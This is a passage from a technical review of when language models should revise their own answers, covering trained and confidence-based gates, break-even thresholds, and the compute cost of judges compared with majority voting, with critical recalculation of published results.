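The break-even rule explains this shape. Suppose a gate ranks the answers from most to least suspicious and the system revises them in that order. The curve rises while the next answer's probability of being wrong is above the break-even threshold, and falls once it drops below. A better gate puts more of the wrong answers first, so the curve climbs faster and reaches a higher peak. The right-hand end of the curve doesn't depend on the gate, because at 100% the system revises every answer.

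Both models were most accurate when they revised 30–35% of their answers, but this is probably a coincidence. ChatGPT got about 22% of these problems wrong, so at that rate it was revising many right answers. LLaMA 70B got 40% wrong, so even at 35% it did not revise at least an eighth of its wrong answers. In later experiments with other revisers, the best rate was different.

### A trained gate with a tuned threshold

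Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, compared a trained gate with the generator's own judgement. Their generators were LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, which newer models have long since surpassed. The gate was a fine-tuned copy of the generator, so it was the same size as the model it judged.

To train the gate, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each training question and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The gate reads the question and the solution, followed by a prompt asking whether the solution is correct. A classification head, a small added layer, converts the model's internal state at the last token into a probability that the solution is wrong. They reweighted the training loss because right and wrong solutions were not equally common.

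They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate development set, rather than assuming a cut-off of 50%, and kept it fixed for the test. A threshold chosen this way accounts for how well the reviser works as well as how well the gate detects errors.

The reviser was either the generator with a prompt or another fine-tuned copy. To train the fine-tuned version, Zhang and colleagues gave the base model a wrong solution and a right one, and had it critique each step of the wrong one. They discarded critiques that had the wrong format or the wrong final answer, and those that didn't lead the model to a correct revision. For LLaMA on GSM8K, this left 14,499 of 56,843 critiques. They then trained the reviser on these to name the first faulty step and write a corrected solution without being given the right one.

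The table gives the share of answers each judge sent for revision. The oracle's rate is the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Judge and reviser | LLaMA, GSM8K | LLaMA, CommonSenseQA | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator prompted to judge itself | 3.7% | 17.5% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| Trained gate, prompted reviser | 2.7% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Trained gate, trained reviser | 19.0% | 3.0% | 27.9% | 0.6% |
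| GPT-4, trained reviser | 63.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% | 38.6% |
| Oracle | 62.8% | 30.3% | 63.7% | 32.8% |

With the prompted reviser, the trained gate requested fewer revisions than the generator did in all four cases. With the trained reviser, it requested more on GSM8K and fewer on CommonSenseQA, so trained gates do not generally request more revisions.

When only the reviser and its tuned threshold changed, the share of LLaMA's GSM8K answers that the trained gate flagged for revision rose from 2.7% with the prompted reviser to 19.0% with the trained one. When an oracle chose which answers to revise, the prompted reviser fixed 4.0% of the wrong ones and the trained reviser fixed 14.0%. Flagging an answer is more worthwhile when the reviser is more likely to fix it. But Gemma's revision rate on CommonSenseQA fell from 2.9% to 0.6%, even though its trained reviser was also much better than the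 prompted one.

### Equal revision rates, unequal gains

On GSM8K, GPT-4 and the oracle sent back almost the same share of LLaMA's answers for revision. GPT-4's choices raised accuracy from 37.2% to 41.4%. The oracle's would have raised it to about 46%, judging by its revision rate and the reviser's success rate. The trained gate reached only 37.5%.

Most of GPT-4's shortfall comes from false alarms, which are right answers that it flagged for revision. It flagged about 835 answers, and about 130 of them were right after revision. The overall gain was 55 right answers, so about 75 of the flagged answers must have been right beforehand. If the reviser fixed 14% of the other 760 or so, as it did for the oracle, those fixes account for 106 of the 130. Only about 24 of the 75 can then have stayed right, so revision would have made about 51 right answers wrong.

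By this estimate, the trained reviser changed about two-thirds of the right answers it received to wrong ones. That rate is very high, but plausible given how the reviser was trained. Every training example contained a wrong solution and a critique identifying an error, so it was never trained to leave a right answer alone.

With a harm rate of about 68% and a recovery rate of 14%, revising an answer improves expected accuracy only if the answer is at least 83% likely to be wrong. The trained gate's results fit this well. It flagged about 251 answers, and the same arithmetic implies that 23 of them were right before revision and 27 afterwards, so about 91% of its flags were correct. It caught only about 28% of the wrong answers, but a gate this weak could not have flagged many more without lowering accuracy, because the reviser made so many right answers wrong.

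On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 flagged too many LLaMA answers for revision. About a third of them were already right, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points, whereas the oracle could have raised it by about 16.

Another experiment shows why a detector's own score can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the LLaMA generator on its own correct solutions, which raised its GSM8K accuracy to 42.7%. They then tried several judges with the trained reviser. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

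| Judge | F1 score | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained gate | 47.3 | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with ten samples | 63.6 | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% |
| Oracle | 100 | 51.4% |

GPT-3.5 detected errors better than the trained gate by this measure, but using it lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Nobody had fitted its judgments to the reviser, whereas the trained gate had a threshold chosen to avoid such losses. Tuning the threshold kept a weak gate from doing harm, but couldn't help it find more errors. More training data for the reviser raised accuracy when GPT-4 or the oracle chose which answers to revise, but not when the trained gate did.

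A later experiment also tested the reviser separately from the decision of when to revise, by having an oracle choose which of GPT-3.5's answers to revise. Reflexion, in which a model writes a reflection on its failed attempt and tries again, fixed only 10.5% of the errors on the harder version of GSM8K, compared with 46.6% for the stored-mistakes method of Li and colleagues.

### When almost any threshold works

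A gate can be much less selective if the reviser rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, using six mathematics benchmarks and four generators with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all of which write long reasoning before their answers.

Their gate uses a frozen language model with only 0.6 billion parameters to read the question and the solution. A classifier with 66,000 parameters then uses that model's internal state at the final answer to estimate whether the answer is right. Jeon and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,874 solutions, half right and half wrong, from a different generator, and used it unchanged for all four test generators.

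A second small classifier chooses where to cut a flagged solution. The system keeps everything before the cut and adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." The generator then finishes the problem. Raising the gate's threshold sends more solutions through this procedure, with the following average results.

| Solutions revised | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.3% |
| 64% | 55.6% |
| 69% | 55.5% |
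| 79% (the default) | 55.3% |
| 91% | 55.2% |
| 100% | 55.2% |

An oracle gate reached 55.9%, 0.7 points more than revising everything. If those 0.7 points are right answers that revision made wrong, the harm rate was about 2%. The oracle's gain implies a recovery rate of about 30%. Revision would then raise expected accuracy whenever an answer has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong, so a gate can gain little accuracy by leaving answers unrevised. On these figures, its main use is to avoid unnecessary revisions, since the 64% setting was as accurate as any.

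Revision helped partly because many of the errors were easy to spot and repair. Each solution had to fit within 8,192 tokens, and the system automatically flagged any that contained no readable final answer. An instruction to finish concisely suits a solution that ran out of tokens. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, drawing 32 independent solutions was as accurate as this method, or slightly more so, for two of the three generators they tested. The third still gained 7 points from revision.

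The classifier also performed well on solutions that all contained an answer, where it could not rely on detecting missing ones. Although it was trained on another model's work, its average AUROC on these solutions was 0.962, so it nearly always rated a right solution above a wrong one.

Jeon and colleagues tried up to three rounds of revision on the same answer with the two smaller Qwen3 generators, and the first round produced most of the gain. When the system accepted a revision only if it raised the gate's score, further rounds added nothing. When it accepted every revision, the 4B generator kept improving, while the 8B generator peaked after two rounds.

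### A threshold chosen without the reviser

Some gates use thresholds that aren't fitted to the revision procedure. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a generator's internal states as the generator works through a problem. When the probe detects a likely error, the system can regenerate the previous step, add an instruction to recheck, or sample four versions of the current step and keep the one whose internal state looks least like an error. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

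The probe uses the Youden threshold, which maximises *t* − *f*, the share of errors caught minus the share of correct cases flagged by mistake. For a gate on whole answers, the formula in the first section instead multiplies *t* by (1 − *a*)*r* and *f* by *ah*. The two criteria agree in general only if those multipliers are equal, which means that revising everything would leave accuracy unchanged. The Youden threshold would flag too few answers when revising everything would raise accuracy, as with Jeon and colleagues' reviser, and too many when it would lower accuracy, as with the LLaMA reviser that spoiled two-thirds of right answers. The size of the mistake depends on how well the gate separates right answers from wrong ones, since a nearly perfect gate would choose almost the same answers under either criterion.

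### Gates that read confidence and format

The gates so far read the answer itself, directly or through a language model's internal states. Zhang's September 2026 study, the source of the worked cases in the first section, used ordinary statistical classifiers that see only a list of measurements about the first answer:

- whether the scoring program can find a final answer, and how long the final line is
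- the length of the prompt and the response, and whether either was too long
- the average, lowest and last token probabilities, and how much they vary
- for yes/no questions, how strongly the generator prefers one answer to the other
- for arithmetic, how confident it is in its number compared with other candidates
- whether the answer it wrote matches the one it rates most probable.

A classifier of this kind can only learn that answers with certain measurements tend to benefit from revision. It can't follow an argument or notice a missing coupon.

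Zhang also changed what the gate learns to predict. The Asker and the LLaMA gate learned to predict whether an answer was wrong. In the version of Zhang's code that the study describes most fully, one classifier predicts whether revision will correct a wrong answer, and another whether it will make a right one wrong. Training therefore requires both the first answer and its revision, but at test time the gate receives only the first answer.

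Suppose the two classifiers put the chance of a recovery at 12% and the chance of harm at 5%. Revising is worthwhile if the two outcomes matter equally, but not if spoiling a right answer counts three times as much as repairing a wrong one. Estimating both chances for each answer avoids assuming that harm and recovery rates are the same for all of them. Zhang's formula for a gate's value includes a weight for harm and a penalty for extra generation, but the experiments set the harm weight to one and the penalty to zero.

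The classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and two methods that combine many small decision trees. The study compared each gate with two alternatives, keeping every first answer and revising every answer. It covered 82 settings, each pairing one of 29 open models with BoolQ, GSM8K or Corr2Cause, the test of causal inference.

| Generator and benchmark | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
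|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The first row shows the clearest success. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.5 points, while using the gate to choose which answers to revise raised it by 5.2. A separate summary lists 276 wrong answers corrected and 106 correct answers made wrong among the revisions the gate triggered, which matches the reported gain.

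For Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the improvement came from revision itself. The separate summary suggests that the gate kept 369 of the 381 recoveries and blocked 20 of the 44 harmful changes. Using the gate therefore produced eight more correct answers than revising everything.

The gate failed completely with Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where it missed a gain of 27.6 points. With the DeepSeek model on the same benchmark, it seems to have let through 46% of the recoveries and 66% of the harmful changes, a worse split than choosing answers at random would have given.

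The gains that these two gates missed may not have reflected better reasoning, though. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause before revision, as one would expect if each gave the same, usually correct answer to every question. No model in the study scored above 85.3%. The revision instruction was for the generator to correct its answer if the premise didn't justify it, which favours "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B may have reached 83.7% largely by switching to "no", without getting better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones.

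### Choosing between a gate and a fixed policy

Zhang also used a selection procedure to pick one of the three policies for each setting. The last column shows the number of settings in which a gate scored higher than both fixed policies, out of those with a gate result.

| Benchmark | Chose keep all | Chose revise all | Chose gate | Gate beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 3 | 24 | 19 of 25 |
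| GSM8K | 6 | 11 | 11 | 5 of 28 |
| Corr2Cause | 3 | 8 | 15 | 5 of 25 |

Gates were useful mainly on BoolQ. Revising every answer usually lowers accuracy there, so a gate can help by blocking harmful changes, and how strongly the generator favors "yes" or "no" directly measures its confidence. The median gain over the first answers was only half a percentage point, or about 16 questions. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer.

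The gates may work partly by detecting badly formatted answers. On BoolQ, a threshold on a single format measurement beat both fixed policies in 15 of 23 runs, and a threshold on a confidence measurement beat them in 10 of 17. The two sets of runs covered different models, so they don't show which kind of measurement is better.

Zhang rightly calls the gate results exploratory. The saved records don't establish which version of the training code produced each result. The newest version sets its thresholds using only training data, but earlier ones searched for thresholds on the validation data they were given. The newest version also only reports when the same questions appear in both training and evaluation, and doesn't stop the run. Either problem could make a gate look better than it is.

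The study also omits the gates' revision rates because some of the records contradict themselves. According to the records, the gate revised 100% of the answers in three settings, yet its accuracy there differed from that of revising every answer. This large comparison therefore doesn't show whether its gates requested revision more or less often than the generators would have.

These doubts weaken the successes more than the failures. A threshold set on the evaluation answers could always match the better of the two fixed policies by flagging everything or nothing. The gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B did far worse than the better policy, so this kind of leak can't have determined its result. But a leak could have contributed to the 5.2-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B. That gain shows that measurements of confidence and format might make a useful gate, but the experiment needs repeating with a clean separation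 between training and test questions.

### Revising when the generator is unsure

The simplest confidence-based gate needs no training. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) tested one on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten possible answers. The gate requests a second answer if the generator's highest probability for any option is too low, or if the entropy across the options is too high. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, from zero when one option has all of it to about 2.3 when ten options share it equally.

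The second prompt repeats the question and the first answer, mentions the uncertainty, and tells the generator to discard its answer and start again. If the system requests a second answer, it always returns that one. The results with DeepSeek-v3.2, released in late 2025, were as follows.

| Policy | Revision rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all first answers | 0% | 60.7% |
| Revise uncertain answers | 61.1% | 84.0% |
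| Revise everything | 100% | 84.4% |

Revising 61% of the answers at random should have produced about 75% accuracy, so choosing the uncertain ones added about nine points. The gate flagged 89% of the wrong answers and 43% of the right ones. The false alarms did little damage, because revision spoiled only 107 of the 3,131 right answers it was given, a harm rate of 3.4%. It repaired 2,912 of the 4,216 wrong ones, a recovery rate of 69%.

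At those rates, revising an answer would improve accuracy on average whenever the answer had more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. The answers the gate left unrevised were wrong 11% of the time, so revising them should have gained about 210 more correct answers, but it gained about 38. The generator's confident wrong answers were probably much harder to fix.

Sun attributes the large improvement to knowledge that the generator has but doesn't use on its first attempt. The results by subject suggest that a problem with the first answers also contributed. DeepSeek-v3.2 initially scored 14% in history and 16% in law, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. After revision it scored 75% and 66%. These two subjects contain an eighth of the questions but account for more than a quarter of the gain. A model that can score 75% in history is unlikely to have been guessing at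 first, so many of its first answers may have been marked wrong because of their format or the way the program read them.

The uncertainty signal also seems to have been cruder than a probability. For right answers, the average entropy equals the average of −ln(highest probability) to six decimal places. Entropy is always larger than that quantity unless every option with a nonzero probability is equally likely, so the recorded probabilities for those answers must have been even splits, with one option at 100%, two at 50% each, three at a third each, and so on.

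Sun's test of 16 pairs of thresholds supports this. It produced only three revision rates, 52.8%, 61.1% and 76.3%, exactly as if the gate flagged answers that left at least four, three or two options open, respectively. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3%. The main experiment reported a revision rate of 61.1%, but its stated thresholds, an entropy of 0.8 and a probability of 0.6, should have produced 76.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives the thresholds as 1.3 and 0.4, which fit the reported rate.

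With the second pair of thresholds, the gate worked much less well on generators that started from better answers.

| Generator, on MMLU-Pro | Revision rate | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Flagged answers initially right | Other answers initially right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 in reasoning mode | 21.0% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 32% | 88% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.5% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 73% | 80% |
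| Qwen3 235B | 65.2% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 78% | 88% |

In reasoning mode, DeepSeek's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. For Qwen3 30B, the answers that the gate flagged were nearly as accurate as those it passed, so it sent back more than half of the answers and raised accuracy by less than one point. On the easier MMLU benchmark, where DeepSeek-v3.2 already scored 91.1%, revision increased the number of correct answers by seven out of 14,042.

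## What a separate judge costs and saves

A revision takes about as much compute as a first answer. The gate has to run on every first answer, including those that need no revision, so it saves compute only if it uses little compute itself and prevents enough revisions.

### A simple cost model

If one first answer costs 1, the average cost per question is

1 + gate + revision rate × (revision + selector).

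The example below uses LLaMA 70B with ART's 13B Asker and Truster and the 36% revision rate measured on GSM8K. It assumes that the compute for a call is proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it reads and writes, that a revision is as long as a first answer, and that the selector judges every revision. The text lengths are averages that Shridhar and colleagues measured in *SCREWS* when ChatGPT did these jobs.

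| Call | Model | Tokens | Cost per call | Share of questions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 70B | 1,081 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Gate | 13B | 974 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Revision | 70B | 1,081 | 1.00 | 36% | 0.36 |
| Selector | 13B | 1,297 | 0.22 | 36% | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | | 1.61 |

Three full answers would total 3, nearly twice as much. The lengths are approximate. *SCREWS* lists a total of 1,184 tokens for the gate's call, but the call's parts add up to 974. Using the higher figure would raise the overall total only to 1.64. Most of the text is worked examples in the prompt, which a server can process once and reuse. Counting only the answers and the gate's questions gives about 1.9, still well below 3.

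A smaller gate doesn't always reduce total compute. The 7B Asker uses about half as much compute per call as the 13B one, but it flagged 48% of answers for revision, which brings the total to 1.68. If the 70B generator did both judging jobs, with the same text lengths and revision rate, the total would be 2.69. Revising every answer and using only the 13B selector would bring the total to 2.22, so adding the gate saves compute if it flags fewer than about 86% of answers.

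The model leaves out waiting time. Independent answers have an advantage here because a server can generate them in parallel. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32B model on hard mathematics problems using one GPU. One answer took 273 seconds and four took 288. A revision can't start until the first answer and the gate have finished, so a flagged question takes about twice as long as a single answer.

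### What training the judges costs

Shridhar and colleagues compared the cost of training ART's judges with that of fine-tuning the 70B generator on GSM8K. The "both judges" row is the sum of their figures for the two judges.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Asker | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 13B Truster | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| Both judges | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 |
| Fine-tuning the 70B model | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 75 |

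According to the paper, training the Truster takes 10 times less compute than fine-tuning the 70B model, and training both judges takes 5 times less. The table doesn't support either figure. Training the Truster took 5 times fewer operations and about 19 times fewer GPU-hours than fine-tuning the 70B model, while training both judges took 3.3 times fewer operations and 15 times fewer GPU-hours. The ratios of 10 and 5 match the operation counts for the Asker alone and the Truster alone, so the paper may have reported them for the wrong models.

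With a 13B Asker, which the table omits, ART reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for the fine-tuned 70B model. With the 7B Asker in the table, ART reached only 61.9%. If training compute grows in proportion to model size, the 13B Asker took about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, which reduces the saving over fine-tuning to a factor of 2.6.

The largest omission is the computation needed to generate the training data. Five answers to each of 7,473 questions is about 37,000 answers from the 70B model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so at 307 tokens per answer, the length *SCREWS* measured for ChatGPT, generating them would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That alone is slightly more than fine-tuning the 70B model takes, since fine-tuning needs only the dataset's own solutions. LLaMA's answers may have been shorter than ChatGPT's, but they would have to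 average fewer than about 200 tokens for ART to take less computation than fine-tuning, even without counting the prompts.

When Shridhar and colleagues trained the 13B Asker on answers from a 13B model instead of a 70B model, LLaMA 70B's accuracy after revision was only slightly lower, at 62.4% compared with 62.7%. Sampling from the smaller model should take less than a fifth as much compute. The 7B Asker, however, needed the 70B model's answers. When trained on answers from a 7B model, it lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 59.2%.

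A fine-tuned model also takes less compute to use, because it answers each question only once. ART adds the compute of 0.61 of an answer to every question. Even if generating the training answers took no compute, this addition would cancel ART's saving in training operations after about 11,000 questions.

ART's advantage is greater when one set of judges serves several generators, or when the generator can't be fine-tuned, as with ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose parameters are not public. Shridhar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks, whereas ART leaves the generator unchanged.

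### The same compute spent on more answers

The compute for judging and revising could instead go to self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one. When Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with GPT-3.5, accuracy was 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

ART raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 77.7% to 82.6%, about the same as self-consistency with three answers, though it started one point higher. If ChatGPT were the size of LLaMA 70B and the Asker flagged about a third of its answers, ART would use slightly more than half as much compute as self-consistency. The judges would add proportionally less compute if ChatGPT were larger.

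ART has an advantage at this low budget. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers, gains nothing from a second answer, because when two answers disagree the vote is a tie, and breaking ties at random gives the same average accuracy as a single answer. With six or nine answers, self-consistency is clearly more accurate than ART, and it needs no training.

Self-correction without a trained judge does much worse by comparison. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, one round took three calls and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. They also tested a debate in which three copies of the model criticised one another's answers. The debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, below self-consistency both times.

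The benefit of voting varies between experiments, however. In *SCREWS*, Shridhar and colleagues found that gated revision using sub-questions was more accurate than voting over three answers and used less computation. Gated revision scored about 73.7%, so voting added at most about two points to the initial 71.6%, compared with nearly six in Huang and colleagues' test. Both papers used the same version of ChatGPT, so the difference presumably comes from the prompts or sampling settings. GLoRe's draft and two revisions also beat three ordinary answers, but its reviser was trained for the task.

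### How many revision tokens a gate saves

Zhang's September 2026 study estimated savings for a wider range of models. It calculated the saving as the share of tokens in all possible revisions that belonged to revisions a policy skipped. The median saving was 56.5% on BoolQ, 30.0% on GSM8K and 2.0% on Corr2Cause.

These percentages exclude the first answer, which the generator always has to write. If revisions are as long as first answers, saving 56.5% of revision tokens on BoolQ reduces total generation by only about 28%. The reduction would be 15% on GSM8K and 1% on Corr2Cause. These savings are relative to revising every answer. Compared with never revising, the BoolQ policy would still generate about 44% more text.

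The estimates don't account for running the gate, collecting labelled examples to train it, or processing revision prompts. The gate avoids that processing whenever it skips a revision, so leaving it out understates the saving. Zhang did not measure waiting time or energy use. The estimates come from the same exploratory experiments as the gate results in the previous section, so they are only a rough guide.

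Saving tokens is not a benefit in itself. A gate that never requests a revision saves 100% by this measure, even if revising would have raised accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause.

### Including cost in the gate's decision

The break-even rule in the first section treated extra generation as free. Suppose a revision costs *c*, measured in first answers, and λ is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the cost of one more answer. Revision is then worthwhile only if the expected gain, *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*, exceeds λ*c*, which gives

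*p* > (*h* + λ*c*)/(*h* + *r*).

In the BoolQ example, requiring a gain of at least two percentage points for each extra answer raises the threshold from 13.5% to about 18%. If λ*c* is greater than the recovery rate, no answer is worth revising.

In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) trained a small classifier to make this kind of trade-off for questions about company reports. After the generator answers, the classifier chooses whether to return the answer, check it lightly for obvious slips, or have the model solve the problem again and compare the results. It uses only information available at that point, such as the question's length, the financial table's size, and the generator's formula and stated confidence.

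To create the training labels, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on every training question. They labelled each question with the option that had the highest value of

correctness − λ × cost,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the total cost is 1 with no check, 2 with a light check and 4 with a new solution. If the first answer is wrong and both checks would fix it, the light check scores 0.8 and the new solution 0.6, so the label is "light check". If neither would fix it, returning the wrong answer scores highest. The Asker's training labels would have requested a revision in both cases.

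Jenq and Shen tested the method on six models, from the 4B Qwen-3.5 to GPT-5.4. On all six, the classifier gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than choosing the same option for every question. It could come close to the accuracy of always solving again while using fewer tokens, and in some cases it was slightly more accurate, probably because it left more correct answers unchanged.

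The comparison somewhat favors the classifier. Jenq and Shen trained a separate classifier for each of 26 values of λ and drew the trade-off curve through the ones that did best on the test questions, so some of those points may look better partly by luck. Producing the training data also takes a lot of compute, because every generator has to run all three options on the 6,251 training questions.

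### Scoring judges and judges that write

Montgomery and colleagues compared the compute used by a judge that only outputs a score with that used by one that writes out its reasoning first. The score-only judge was a 1.5B model, trained with a loss like the Truster's to score solutions from a 32B generator. The reasoning judge was Heimdall, a trained 32B model.

Generating 32 answers to a competition problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations on average. Scoring them added only 2%, partly because the small judge read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Checking each answer once with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 50% more than generating the answers and about 76 times as much as scoring them. The difference in time was even larger. Generation took 1,434 seconds and scoring took 1.66 seconds, while two written checks of each answer took 3,424 seconds.

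The scoring judge was most useful when combined with voting. In a weighted vote, the system adds the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

| Method for choosing among 32 answers | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average single answer | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8% | 63.9% |
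| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 65.0% |

On AIME, choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than an ordinary vote. With many candidates, the judge is more likely to give a wrong solution a very high score. The weighted vote limits the effect of such errors and scored about two points higher than the ordinary vote, using 2% more compute.

A gate that uses this little compute would have little effect on ART's total compute. If both judges used none, the total would fall from 1.61 to 1.36, and the 0.36 above 1 would come entirely from revisions. Any further savings would require requesting fewer revisions.

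### When a check is worth more than another answer

Written checks can look efficient if their own cost isn't counted. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared them with self-consistency at equal compute. If the same model writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, the total cost in solutions is

*S*(1 + *kV*),

where *k* is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained checker had a *k* of 2, so checking eight solutions four times each costs as much as writing 72 solutions. With a 13B checker and a 70B generator, the same arithmetic gives a cost of about 20, but Singhi and colleagues did not test a smaller checker.

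With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, checking each solution 32 times matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute for the checks is included, this method needed 8 times as much compute to match self-consistency and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, checking needed 4 times as much compute to match self-consistency and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%. These small gains are uncertain because the main mathematics test had only 128 problems.

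Checking was useful mainly after generating more solutions stopped helping, which happened at around 128 solutions for the 8B model. It also helped more on hard problems, where the right answer may be among the samples without being the most common one. As compute grew, the best split included more solutions and more checks of each, but the number of solutions grew faster. Under the fitted formulas, the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

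For written checks, the fine-tuned checker needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same accuracy. Montgomery and colleagues found a similar crossover with Heimdall. When Heimdall checked each answer twice, it beat the small scorer combined with voting only at budgets above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 35 answers from the 32B generator.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks an answer into steps, has language models check each step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The system generated 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for a single answer. On 100 science questions from GPQA, it certified 35% of its attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right.

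Gupta and colleagues then generated eight independent answers per question, using about as many output tokens as the checking system, and accepted an answer only when enough of the eight agreed. This voting method also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The 4.8-point difference in accuracy is inconclusive, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. With 30 samples per question, voting used 57% more tokens than the checking system and answered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

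Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it is harder to use on free-form text. Gupta and colleagues limited their comparison to multiple-choice questions for this reason. A gate doesn't need to compare answers because it judges one at a time.

Recent methods also decide which checks to run. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats generating another candidate and running a resource-intensive check as alternatives within one search. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports an experiment on partial solutions to competition problems, in which checking all of them took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Adding lightweight filters before the verifier reduced this to 58 calls and raised accuracy to 47.6%, and adding a learned score brought the results to 54 calls and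 51.8%.

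## Where trained judges fail

A judge that does well in testing can do worse in use. It was trained on one generator's answers to one kind of question, and its training labels may contain errors. A system that keeps revising until the judge approves also tends to select answers that the judge approves by mistake.

### A different generator

A gate learns to recognise the mistakes that tend to be made by the model whose answers it was trained on. To see how much this matters, Shridhar and colleagues trained each Asker twice, once on LLaMA 70B's answers and once on answers from a model of the Asker's own size. They then used both versions to decide when LLaMA 70B and ChatGPT should revise their answers on GSM8K.

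| Asker | Source of training answers | LLaMA 70B after revision | ChatGPT after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | | 59.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B | 7B model | 59.2% | 80.7% |
| 7B | 70B model | 61.3% | 80.9% |
| 13B | 13B model | 62.4% | 82.1% |
| 13B | 70B model | 62.7% | 82.2% |

The source mattered for LLaMA 70B but hardly for ChatGPT, which Shridhar and colleagues attribute to both sources being unlike ChatGPT. A mismatched Asker can still help, though. Every Asker raised ChatGPT's accuracy by about three points or more, while the well-matched 7B Asker raised LLaMA 70B's by only 1.6, which may be because ChatGPT was better at revising.

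A judge can fail on a new generator partly because its acceptance threshold no longer fits. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 generators on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often than the 8B model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A small labelled sample is enough to correct for this without retraining the judge.

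A check that only passes or fails an answer has no threshold to adjust. The original tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. An Asker that outputs only "Yes" or "No" also has no threshold to adjust unless its developers use the probability it assigns to the word.

### A different task

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found that their trained gates, which already limited the whole system, transferred poorly to other tasks. Iyengar's results include a clearer example, Weaver, a scorer that combines the verdicts of many weaker judges. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when ordinary language-model judges chose. On GPQA's science questions, Weaver reached only about 43%, below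 the 46–49% from a single call to one of those judges.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can fail when a few wrong answers get very high scores, as in Montgomery and colleagues' AIME test. It is hard to predict whether this will happen on a new task, so Iyengar recommends first testing each candidate method on a small labelled sample of the task.

### Labels that reward the wrong thing

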